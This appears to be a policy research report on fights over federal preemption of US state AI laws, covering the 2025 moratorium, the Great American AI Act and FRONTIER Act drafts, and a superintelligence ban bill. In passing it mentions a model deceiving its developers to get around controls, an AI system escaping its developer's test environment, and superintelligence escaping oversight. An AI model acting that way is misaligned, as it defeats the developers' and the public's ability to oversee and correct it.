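State officials objected first, because the ban threatened laws they had written or had to enforce. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in mid-May, before the House voted. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) examined state laws in five areas to see which ones the ban might cancel. The areas included children's online safety, consumer protection and governments' own use of AI, but not catastrophic risk.

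Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* notes that Sanders supported the rest of the bill. A Republican senator could therefore side with the governors without opposing Trump's agenda. Cruz later blamed the defeat on China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) notes that he did not mention the many Republican state officials who had also opposed him.

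Child-safety groups feared the moratorium would block state laws on chatbots, social media and sexual images made with AI. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She called the moratorium "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

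Musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Unions were worried about jobs, safety and lawsuits. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents more than 40,000 workers, said the moratorium would stop states from protecting them from automation. The Writers Guild of America East published the Senate's telephone number and told people to call. *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, collects these and many other statements.

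Consumer and civil liberties groups had the widest range of complaints, from robocalls to discrimination in housing and credit. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, thought the moratorium's text could block lawsuits over wrongful deaths. Religious and family organisations on both the left and the right opposed the ban, including the media ministry of the liberal United Church of Christ and the socially conservative Minnesota Family Council. The council signed the same letter on child safety as the NAACP and the American Federation of Teachers.

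Populist conservatives distrusted technology companies. Many believed social media firms had censored them during the pandemic, according to Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, argued that the ban would override states' efforts to restrain these firms without replacing them. Some populists also feared AI for reasons closer to those of AI safety advocates. Greene said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet", as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The broadcaster Steve Bannon warned his audience about AI that improves itself, according to Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025).

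AI safety groups did much of the organising. MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that lobbies on AI, helped assemble one coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups and another of 260 state legislators. ARI also gathered over 25,000 petitions from voters and arranged a press conference for Republican state lawmakers. This is ARI's own account, but others confirm that both coalitions existed.

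### From the compromise to the vote

Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats 47. Because the ban was already in the bill, opponents needed a majority to pass an amendment removing it, and a tie would have failed. Even with every Democrat's vote, opponents needed four Republicans.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been one of the ban's most outspoken Republican critics. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and listed exemptions for state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she also hoped Cruz would help advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

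At 9:55 that evening the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis of the new text, *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025). Arnold and Bullock noticed that the listed laws were exempt only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act applies almost exclusively to AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. They concluded that the compromise would probably not protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save, and that companies would go to court over them either way.

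Supporters of the ban disagreed. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the new text only gave examples of generally applicable laws, which the ban had never covered. No court ever had to decide who was right, but Senator Blackburn, who had made the deal to protect children and musicians, now had to worry that it might not protect either group.

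Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, and the Commerce Committee's Democrats quoted it at length. A coalition of well over 100 organisations, including Encode and the prominent children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, made the same argument in a letter. Common Sense Media added that nobody had consulted it about the wording. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, considered the compromise worse than the original because it could also stop courts from applying common law to AI.

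Conservatives began their own campaign at eight that morning. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* reconstructs the day from interviews. Mike Davis, a conservative activist and lawyer, phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of his show, *War Room*. Bannon had assumed that Blackburn's agreement settled the matter, but Davis told him that the compromise was worse than the original. The two spent the day urging listeners to call their senators. Davis later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts, which would be about 170 for each of the 53 Republican senators if spread evenly.

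Bannon also told Blackburn that his audience would support her if she withdrew. Around 6 p.m. he announced on air that she had. She confirmed it two hours later, and at about 9 p.m. she filed an amendment to remove the whole provision, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor. By Nguyen's count, Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul brought the opponents to 50 votes. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on, making 51.

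Cruz's one remaining hope was a public endorsement from Trump. He said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Davis was texting Trump to ask him to stay neutral. Lobbyists heard a rumour that Trump would make a statement at 1 a.m., but none came. The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m., and Cruz himself voted to remove the ban.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment, and he may not have meant it as a vote for the moratorium. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) quotes a source who thought the vote might have been a mistake, while *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* attributes it to a policy of opposing every amendment. The 99 votes for the amendment also do not mean that 99 senators opposed preemption. Once four Republicans had decided to vote with the Democrats, the moratorium was going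 to lose, and the other 48 Republicans who joined them had nothing to gain by defending an unpopular measure.

### Whose pressure changed votes

Blackburn's withdrawal was the turning point. Cruz had bargained with her as if he needed her support, and he said afterwards that the deal "would have passed easily" if she had kept to it. The ban might have failed even without her withdrawal, since News From The States also expected Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin to oppose it.

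Accounts differ on why Blackburn withdrew. Republican staff and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also credited them, although his organisation had opposed the ban too. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. All of these people had reasons to prefer their version. Bannon and Davis gain influence if senators fear them, and a senator does not want to look as if a podcaster changed her mind.

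In her own statement, reproduced in Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025), Blackburn mentioned the legislators, parents and Tennessee artists she had worked with and concluded that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". This matches the objection LawAI had published the night before. Most likely, the legal analysis gave Blackburn a reason to leave the deal, while the conservative campaign made it safer to leave and riskier to stay.

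| Opponents | What they had that AI safety groups lacked | Evidence that it affected the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general and state legislators | Elected office and existing laws to defend, in both parties | Tennessee's attorney general appeared with Blackburn at an event on 18 June |
| Republican governors | Standing within Trump's party | Support among Republicans weakened after weeks of criticism from the states |
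| Child-safety groups and parents | Personal testimony, and authority on whether the exemption would protect children | Blackburn named parents when she withdrew |
| Musicians | A major industry in Blackburn's home state | The compromise tried to exempt their law, and she named them when she withdrew |
| Unions | Millions of members and close ties to Democrats | No known effect on a Republican vote |
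| Religious and family groups | Congregations, and trust among social conservatives | No known effect on a particular vote |
| Populist conservatives | Republican voters who would phone, and access to Trump | Calls to senators, talks with Blackburn and Trump's silence |
| Consumer and civil liberties groups | Lawyers and experience in many areas of law | They helped spread the argument about the loophole |

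Unions may have helped keep Democrats opposed to the ban, though this effect is hard to see. Nearly all Democrats opposed it from the start, so no one had to win them over. But after losing Blackburn as a partner, Cruz might have looked for a Democrat to replace her, and pressure from unions and consumer groups would have made one harder to find.

AI safety groups connected these organisations and got a usable legal argument to them within hours. Transformer wrote that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without Encode, ARI and LawAI. That is plausible, but the evidence does not show that the three groups changed a vote on their own. Davis's complaint about the compromise resembled LawAI's, and he and Bannon described the compromise's loophole as "semi-truck sized". He could have got the point from LawAI or by reading the amendment.

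The Senate also did not endorse the goals of AI safety advocates. Blackburn had been willing to accept a ban as long as it spared laws on children and musicians. Transformer judged that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. Nobody can test this, but Blackburn's behaviour supports it. AI safety advocates benefited because Cruz's ban was so broad that it threatened almost everyone else's laws too.

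### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, this time with Trump's open support. Hawley, Greene and Sanders objected again, according to *Technology states fight Trump's AI push* (2025), and on 25 November a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general sent Congress another letter. UnHerd (2025) found Bannon, Newsom and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida on the same side. The final defence bill did not include the provision.

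This second defeat suggests that Trump's silence in June was not the only thing that saved state laws. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the defence bill, unlike the budget bill, could be filibustered and so needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

Trump then acted without Congress. In December he signed an executive order that told federal agencies to identify state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, challenge them in court and withhold some federal money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would have to persuade judges or put financial pressure on the states. New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

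The order also called for a federal law that would replace conflicting state rules but keep state protections for children. Blackburn's compromise was meant to keep them too. Both exemptions addressed the concerns of the coalition's most sympathetic members but left state laws on frontier models exposed to preemption. The June exemption failed partly because LawAI and others could show that its wording might not work. Better drafting could have kept Blackburn in the deal, and AI safety advocates would have needed another argument to win her vote.

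### Do diverse coalitions do better?

Political scientists have tested whether a coalition gains from having diverse members. In a study he summarised in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Geoff Lorenz recorded which interest groups had publicly supported or opposed each of more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. He then looked at which bills congressional committees took up.

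Committees favoured bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Having more supporters did not help, and larger coalitions did somewhat worse once Lorenz accounted for other factors. Donations from the groups' political action committees made almost no difference. Lorenz explains that a committee has little time and wants to spend it on bills that can pass. If hospitals, churches and unions all support a bill, it will probably appeal to legislators from many kinds of district.

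The study cannot rule out that groups prefer to back bills that already look likely to advance. It also covers only the committee stage, whereas the moratorium was defeated on the Senate floor. But Lorenz compares two bills from Trump's first term that are closer to this case. The opponents of the 2017 bill to repeal Obamacare were much more diverse than its supporters, and it failed. That year's tax bill had many opponents, but they represented a narrower range of interests than its supporters did, and it passed. Lorenz suggests that diverse opposition to the health bill may have given wavering senators political cover. The Republican governors and *War Room* listeners may have given Blackburn and Collins similar cover.

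*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) found that diversity can also hurt a coalition. Junk studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Britain, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, and measured whether each coalition got the policy it wanted. Diverse coalitions did better than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but worse on issues that attracted few. Different kinds of groups find it hard to coordinate, and when few others are paying attention, policymakers have less reason to care how broad a coalition's support is.

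By late June the moratorium had drawn in many groups, and Junk would expect a diverse coalition to help on an issue like that. Much of what AI safety advocates want gets less attention, such as the details of how an agency tests models or defines a reportable incident. Her results suggest that a few expert groups who agree with each other might do better on those issues than a coalition of 130, though she studied European countries, whose politics differ from those of the United States.

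*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) gives a reason not to apply this too strictly. The study examined comments that groups co-signed on nearly 350 proposed rules from US federal agencies. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, even though rulemaking usually gets little public attention, but they did not favour bipartisan coalitions. The left-right alliance that was so useful in the Senate might therefore add little at an agency, where officials do not need Republican votes.

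### Why blocking is easier than passing

The opponents of the moratorium were defending the status quo, in which states could regulate AI. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied a random sample of 98 issues on which groups had lobbied the federal government. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, largely because the status quo was so hard to change. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that defenders of the status quo engaged in far fewer activities than its challengers. According to a Cato Institute review of the 2009 book, defenders often did not have to mobilise at all.

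Winning at a single veto point helps a bill's opponents more than its supporters. Suppose a bill has to get past five veto points and has an independent 80% chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If its supporters guarantee a win at one point, that chance rises only to 41%, but if its opponents do, it falls to zero.

Defeating the moratorium was harder than most successful defences of the status quo, because it had already passed the House, could not be filibustered and had the support of Republican leaders. It would probably have become law if its opponents had done nothing on 30 June, so they had to win a vote to keep things as they were.

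The moratorium's defeat is weak evidence about winning new laws. Removing the ban required the votes of four Republican senators on one night. A federal law on frontier models would ordinarily need 60 votes in the Senate, which in 2025 meant at least 13 Republicans if every Democrat agreed. The ban's opponents also didn't have to agree on an alternative. Musicians, dockworkers and Bannon's listeners could all support an amendment that only deleted text. A bill to regulate AI would have to specify which companies it covered, what they must do and who would enforce it, and each choice could drive some of these allies away.

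The coalition has struggled with this since. In *The Flood*, Leicht described it as good at mobilising against measures but hard to redirect towards a deal. Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the same Future of Life Institute conference in September 2026, but in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) still could not tell what action would follow.

The disadvantage of defending is that a group must win every time. With an 80% chance of blocking each attempt, it has only about a 41% chance of blocking four in a row. On the issues they followed, Baumgartner and colleagues found significantly more policy change after four years than after two, which the Progressive Policy Institute took as a sign that persistence works. That lesson applies to the technology industry as much as to its critics, so a coalition that formed for one emergency has to be ready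 to regroup whenever preemption returns.

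## The Great American AI Act: whether to trade state powers for federal rules

Preemption returned to Congress in June 2026, and this time its supporters offered federal rules in exchange. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest AI developers to undergo audits and report safety incidents, and it would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Most members of the coalition that had defeated the 2025 moratorium rejected the offer rather than bargain over it.

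Obernolte had supported the moratorium, while Trahan had called it "morally bankrupt", according to the Massachusetts politics newsletter MASSterList. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner and that Trahan agreed because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Obernolte would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) concluded that overriding state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise. The need for Democratic votes strengthened the coalition's position because its unions and consumer groups had close ties to Democrats.

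### What the draft offered

Most of the draft's duties for developers came from the California, New York and Illinois laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. They would also have had to hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Department of Commerce office that tests AI models. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which had a budget of $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

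Licensing mattered because companies choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expected auditors under the Illinois law to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. CAISI could have set rules on conflicts of interest and revoked the licences of lenient auditors. The Department of Commerce could also have set minimum standards for safety frameworks, whereas California lets a company satisfy the law with a few general statements. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules too, which would have helped if the Trump administration did little to enforce them.

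Some of the duties were weaker than those in state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the deadline for reporting most incidents would have matched California's, which is longer than those in New York and Illinois. Developers would not have had to report a model that deceived them to get around controls, which California requires in some cases.

In exchange, states would have lost the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said states would keep their laws on how people deploy and use AI, along with general laws such as those on civil rights and privacy. It said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models, but Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

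The main dispute was over what counted as development. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), more than 130 groups argued that companies control what a model does mostly through training. On that view, a state rule against chatbots that help people build biological weapons would regulate development, even if it applied only to released products.

Bullock expected courts to reason similarly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court overturned a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law did not let states do. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and that it might override state rules on chatbots for children. Child-safety groups with little interest in frontier models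 therefore had their own reason to oppose the draft.

### The campaign against Trahan

Opposition began before the sponsors published the bill's text. On 21 May, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and more than 40 other groups, including Encode and the Future of Life Institute, urged Trahan to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws". They called her a champion on their issues and offered to help write a federal law that left state laws in place.

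Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) went further and began advertising in her district on 1 June, three days before the draft came out. In *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, MacKenzie says the ads told voters to phone Trahan and sign a petition that already had more than 4,000 signatures. ARI spent at least $100,000 on the campaign. One ad showed civil rights marches from the 1960s and accused Trahan of siding with "AI oligarchs" who wanted to undo those rights. The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots linked to a suicide and a school shooting.

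ARI's president, Brad Carson, was more measured in a Boston Globe article quoted in MASSterList. He agreed that the draft preserved general laws and many rules on deployment, but did not think this was enough to protect the public. MASSterList's columnist found it hard to see what the ads could achieve besides alienating an ally or warning others not to work with Republicans.

The published draft also drew hostile reactions. Carson said the draft would turn the "current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling and called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the attention to catastrophic risk but said the draft did not justify overriding state laws. In the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), the three Democrats who lead the House Commission on AI and the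 Innovation Economy said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the flight attendants' union answered "Hard no" in the AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*.

Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to drop the preemption clause. ARI helped with their letter, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), a release from Massachusetts state senator Michael Moore. The Demand Progress letter followed on 18 June. Its signatories said they liked some of the draft, including its transparency rules, but Congress could pass those "on their own merits" and should not have to accept preemption in return.

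Besides safety groups and their allies, industry groups objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The draft might well have failed even if every AI safety group had endorsed it.

### How the FRONTIER Act changed the offer

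In late July, Obernolte, Trahan and the four other members who had released the draft introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. They dropped the draft's education and workforce sections and limited preemption to three subjects related to catastrophic risk.

| | 2025 moratorium | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Most laws aimed at AI | Laws specifically regulating AI development | New duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
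| Duration | 10 years, or 5 in the failed compromise | 3 years | No end date |
| Federal rules in exchange | None | Safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed auditors | Similar duties, plus emergency powers over dangerous models |

The new bill protects state laws on harm to children. It also sorts developers by size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must have a licensed organisation judge whether their safety measures are adequate. Somewhat smaller developers need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks.

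The most important addition lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continues.

In other respects, the bill is worse for advocates than the draft. It has no end date for preemption, no $100 million a year for CAISI and no protection for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* quotes Carson's complaint that preemption would start at once, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers a year to publish their frameworks. The largest developers would not need a licensed assessor until at least a year after the government had approved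 one.

This gap would be less serious if existing state duties survived. They might, because the bill stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new" duties. But according to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. If courts followed the summary, developers could go a year without a state or federal duty to publish a framework.

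Some critics of the draft nonetheless praised the new bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better" than the draft, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. Bullock, who had judged the draft "net-negative as written", called the new bill the best on AI safety that anyone had introduced.

### Leicht's case against the coalition

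Anton Leicht liked the June draft and thought safety groups had handled it badly. He argued that a coalition built to defeat preemption cannot later accept it in exchange for federal rules, that attacks on one sponsor discourage future sponsors, and that rejecting the draft gave up useful safety rules.

Leicht expected most of the coalition to refuse any deal that accepted preemption in exchange for narrow safety rules, because its members would not all benefit. An AI safety group might accept the loss of some state powers in return for audits of frontier models, but a teachers' union would get little from those audits and could lose state protections for its members. A safety group that accepted such a deal anyway would risk losing these allies before the next attempt at preemption.

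Coalition membership had already limited what safety groups could do. Before the draft appeared, ARI had joined the AFL-CIO in a letter on the Economic Policy Institute's website asking for federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling". Encode and the Future of Life Institute had signed the May letter against any preemption deal. The coalition also affected what ARI told the public, since its ads were about children and civil rights and did not mention the draft's rules on catastrophic risk, though ARI exists partly to promote such rules.

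But the coalition's resistance depended on how much power the states would lose. Bullock thought that most safety groups, and probably child-safety groups, would support or at least stop opposing a bill that replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act was much closer to that kind of bill, and Encode and ARI both responded to it more warmly. Neither endorsed preemption, however, so Leicht may still be right that the coalition as a whole could not have accepted a trade.

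There is less evidence that the ads discouraged other sponsors. Leicht asked how many members of Congress had stayed away from the draft because safety groups attacked it, but he could not name any. Trahan did not withdraw, and all five of her original partners joined her in introducing the FRONTIER Act. But she faced only token opposition for re-election, and a member in a close race might have reacted differently. Nobody can count the members who privately decided not to get involved, so interviews with congressional staff would be better evidence than the list of sponsors.

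The safety rules the coalition gave up are the weakest part of the argument, because Leicht conceded that the draft would probably have failed anyway. Bullock, one of the rules' best-informed supporters, noted that neither main sponsor seemed to have the support of party leaders. He also thought that passing the draft unchanged would have done more harm than good, mainly because it would have blocked stronger state laws from 2027 through 2029.

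Leicht's broader concern was that Trahan's experience could discourage later compromise bills, even though this one was unlikely to pass. A politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with unions or child-safety groups might decide that proposing a compromise is not worth the trouble.

### Why opponents expected better terms

The coalition could bargain with its support for preemption, which companies and the White House badly wanted. Companies had long asked for a single national standard, and the May letter described preemption as the White House's main priority in AI policy. If advocates helped Congress pass preemption in exchange for modest rules, they would have little left to offer when they wanted stronger ones. State laws were also easier to pass than federal ones. Illinois enacted its audit requirement a month after the draft appeared, so Congress would have to offer more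 to match what states already required.

This bargaining power is limited because companies want preemption most when state laws conflict, and the Demand Progress letter described the existing ones as "intentionally harmonized". That was a good answer to warnings about a patchwork of state laws, but it also meant that companies had less reason to accept strict federal rules to replace them. Advocates probably got more bargaining power from the threat of stronger state laws in the future than from the laws already in force.

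The FRONTIER Act is the best evidence that waiting could bring better terms, since it appeared only seven weeks after the draft. Representative Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors considerably narrowed preemption, which had attracted the most criticism.

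They had published the draft to collect comments, though, and might have made the same changes without a campaign. Trahan's office had told Bullock that it might strengthen the whistleblower protections and the enforcement of audits. In the same release, Representative Erin Houchin mentioned an AI system that had escaped from its developer's test environment that week, and that incident also made stricter rules easier to defend. The opposition probably helped narrow the preemption clause, but it is harder to say whether attack ads achieved anything that the letters and legal criticism would not have.

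### Taking a deal now or waiting for a better one

A group deciding whether to accept an offer can compare its value with that of a later one. The earlier formula, which multiplied a bill's benefit by its chance of adoption, needs an allowance for delay:

value of waiting = chance of a better deal × (its benefit − what is lost through delay)

In this invented example, federal rules are worth 50 points, but preemption removes state laws worth 20, so the deal is worth 30. A better deal would be worth 60 points if it started today. A year's delay would reduce that to 50, because the rules could not prevent harm that happened during the wait. If the better deal never comes, the group is left with the present situation, which counts as zero.

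| What the group believes | Accept now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions, with a 70% chance of a better deal | 50 − 20 = 30 | 70% × (60 − 10) = 35 | Wait |
| The chance of a better deal is only 50% | 30 | 50% × 50 = 25 | Accept |
| AI could do serious harm within a year, so delay costs 30 | 30 | 70% × (60 − 30) = 21 | Accept |
| Preemption would block many strong state laws, so it costs 40 | 50 − 40 = 10 | 70% × 50 = 35 | Wait |

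Under the starting assumptions, waiting is better if the chance of an improved offer is above 60%. If preemption subtracts 40 points, the chance only has to be above 20%. If the deal is harmful overall, as Bullock thought the June draft was, the group should reject it even if it expects no better offer.

The table assumes that the group can get the deal by accepting it. In June, though, advocates could only decide whether to support a draft that would probably fail. If the draft had a 10% chance of passing with their support, and its failure would not affect later offers, supporting it would be worth 10% × 30 + 90% × 35 = 34.5 points, almost the same as the 35 points from waiting.

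How a group opposes the draft can matter more. If its attacks discourage sponsors and reduce the chance of a better deal from 70% to 50%, waiting is worth only 25 points. If its opposition pushes sponsors to improve their terms and raises the chance to 80%, waiting is worth 40. Leicht feared the first outcome and the coalition expected the second. The FRONTIER Act is short-run evidence for the coalition's view, but it came from the same sponsors, so it cannot show whether others stayed away. A group could also publicly reject the preemption clause while telling the sponsors what it would accept, to try to get better terms without discouraging them.

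Estimates of the harm from delay depend partly on what the government does without a new law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model. Bullock argued that officials would keep improvising, with little legal process, until Congress gave them proper powers. He also stressed that federal agencies need time to hire experts and learn to regulate AI, so starting a year later could leave them unprepared for another year.

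The loss from waiting was smaller in other ways. State laws remained in force in the meantime. The June draft would have given companies a year after enactment before their first audit, so even if Congress had passed it that summer, the audits would have done little about models released in 2026. An advocate who expected catastrophic risks within months would have had more reason to ask for emergency powers, which the June draft lacked, than to accept the draft quickly.

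### A joint request to the Senate

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a list of minimum requirements for a federal AI law. The letter, on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), followed a summer of incidents involving AI agents, and senators were already drafting their own legislation. It tested whether such a mixed coalition could agree on what it wanted from Congress as well as what it opposed.

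They agreed that the government, not companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI, that independent evaluation of models should be compulsory, and that federal law should set a floor and let states add stricter rules. The first two demands went beyond the June draft in at least one respect, since CAISI would have written only voluntary standards for the AI industry as a whole and left each developer to set its own risk thresholds.

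The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, as well as safety groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. All of them agreed that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". This suggests the alliance could unite around more than child safety and dislike of technology companies.

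But the group was much smaller than the one that had opposed the draft. Only eight of its 20 organisations had signed the Demand Progress letter in June, and no union signed the September letter. Unions may have had other reasons for staying out, but the letter contained nothing specifically about jobs or workplaces. The signatories' minimum demands also left out whistleblower protection and additional rules on chatbots for children. The shorter list made agreement easier but gave some former allies less reason to join.

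The letter also left the hardest details open: which companies the standards should cover, which agency should write them and when the government could stop a model. Senators could use it to predict what these groups would oppose, but not as the text of a bill. On preemption, the signatories warned against giving up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". Some of them might accept an exchange for stronger standards, but as a group they demanded a floor, which ruled that out. The FRONTIER Act did not meet this demand, even after its sponsors narrowed preemption.

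By early December 2026, Congress had not passed either of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals, and preemption of state AI laws was still only a proposal. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Its narrower preemption would leave states free to regulate most uses of AI, but would permanently limit what they could require of developers on catastrophic risk.

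## Calls to ban superintelligence: asking for more than can pass now

The dispute over the FRONTIER Act was about terms that Congress might accept. Other advocates have asked for a ban on superintelligence, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned that demand into a bill. The bill has almost no chance of becoming law in this Congress, so by the earlier formula for comparing bills, almost all of its value must come from its effect on later laws.

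### From a six-month pause to a ban

The idea is older than today's AI. *Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article, traces it to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that AI able to improve itself could quickly escape human oversight. The first demand to draw wide attention was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, and governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies refused, as quoted in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

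No leading company paused, and no government forced one to. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. But in the week after the letter, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording, though the research group Rethink Priorities got only 51% when it repeated the poll. Some advocates concluded that politicians were more timid about the subject than their voters, and that asking openly might change this.

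In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Many of the signatories had little else in common. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Such different people could all sign partly because the statement left out most of what a law would need, so they did not have to agree on how to recognise superintelligence, who would enforce the prohibition or how to punish a company that ignored it.

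On 25 March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress enacted a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill's opening findings cite both the letter and the statement.

### What the bill would prohibit

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

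The definition seems to have changed between the two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released first, covered AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the later version as covering a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. The difference matters because some current models arguably match people on many tasks already. Both versions also cover AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

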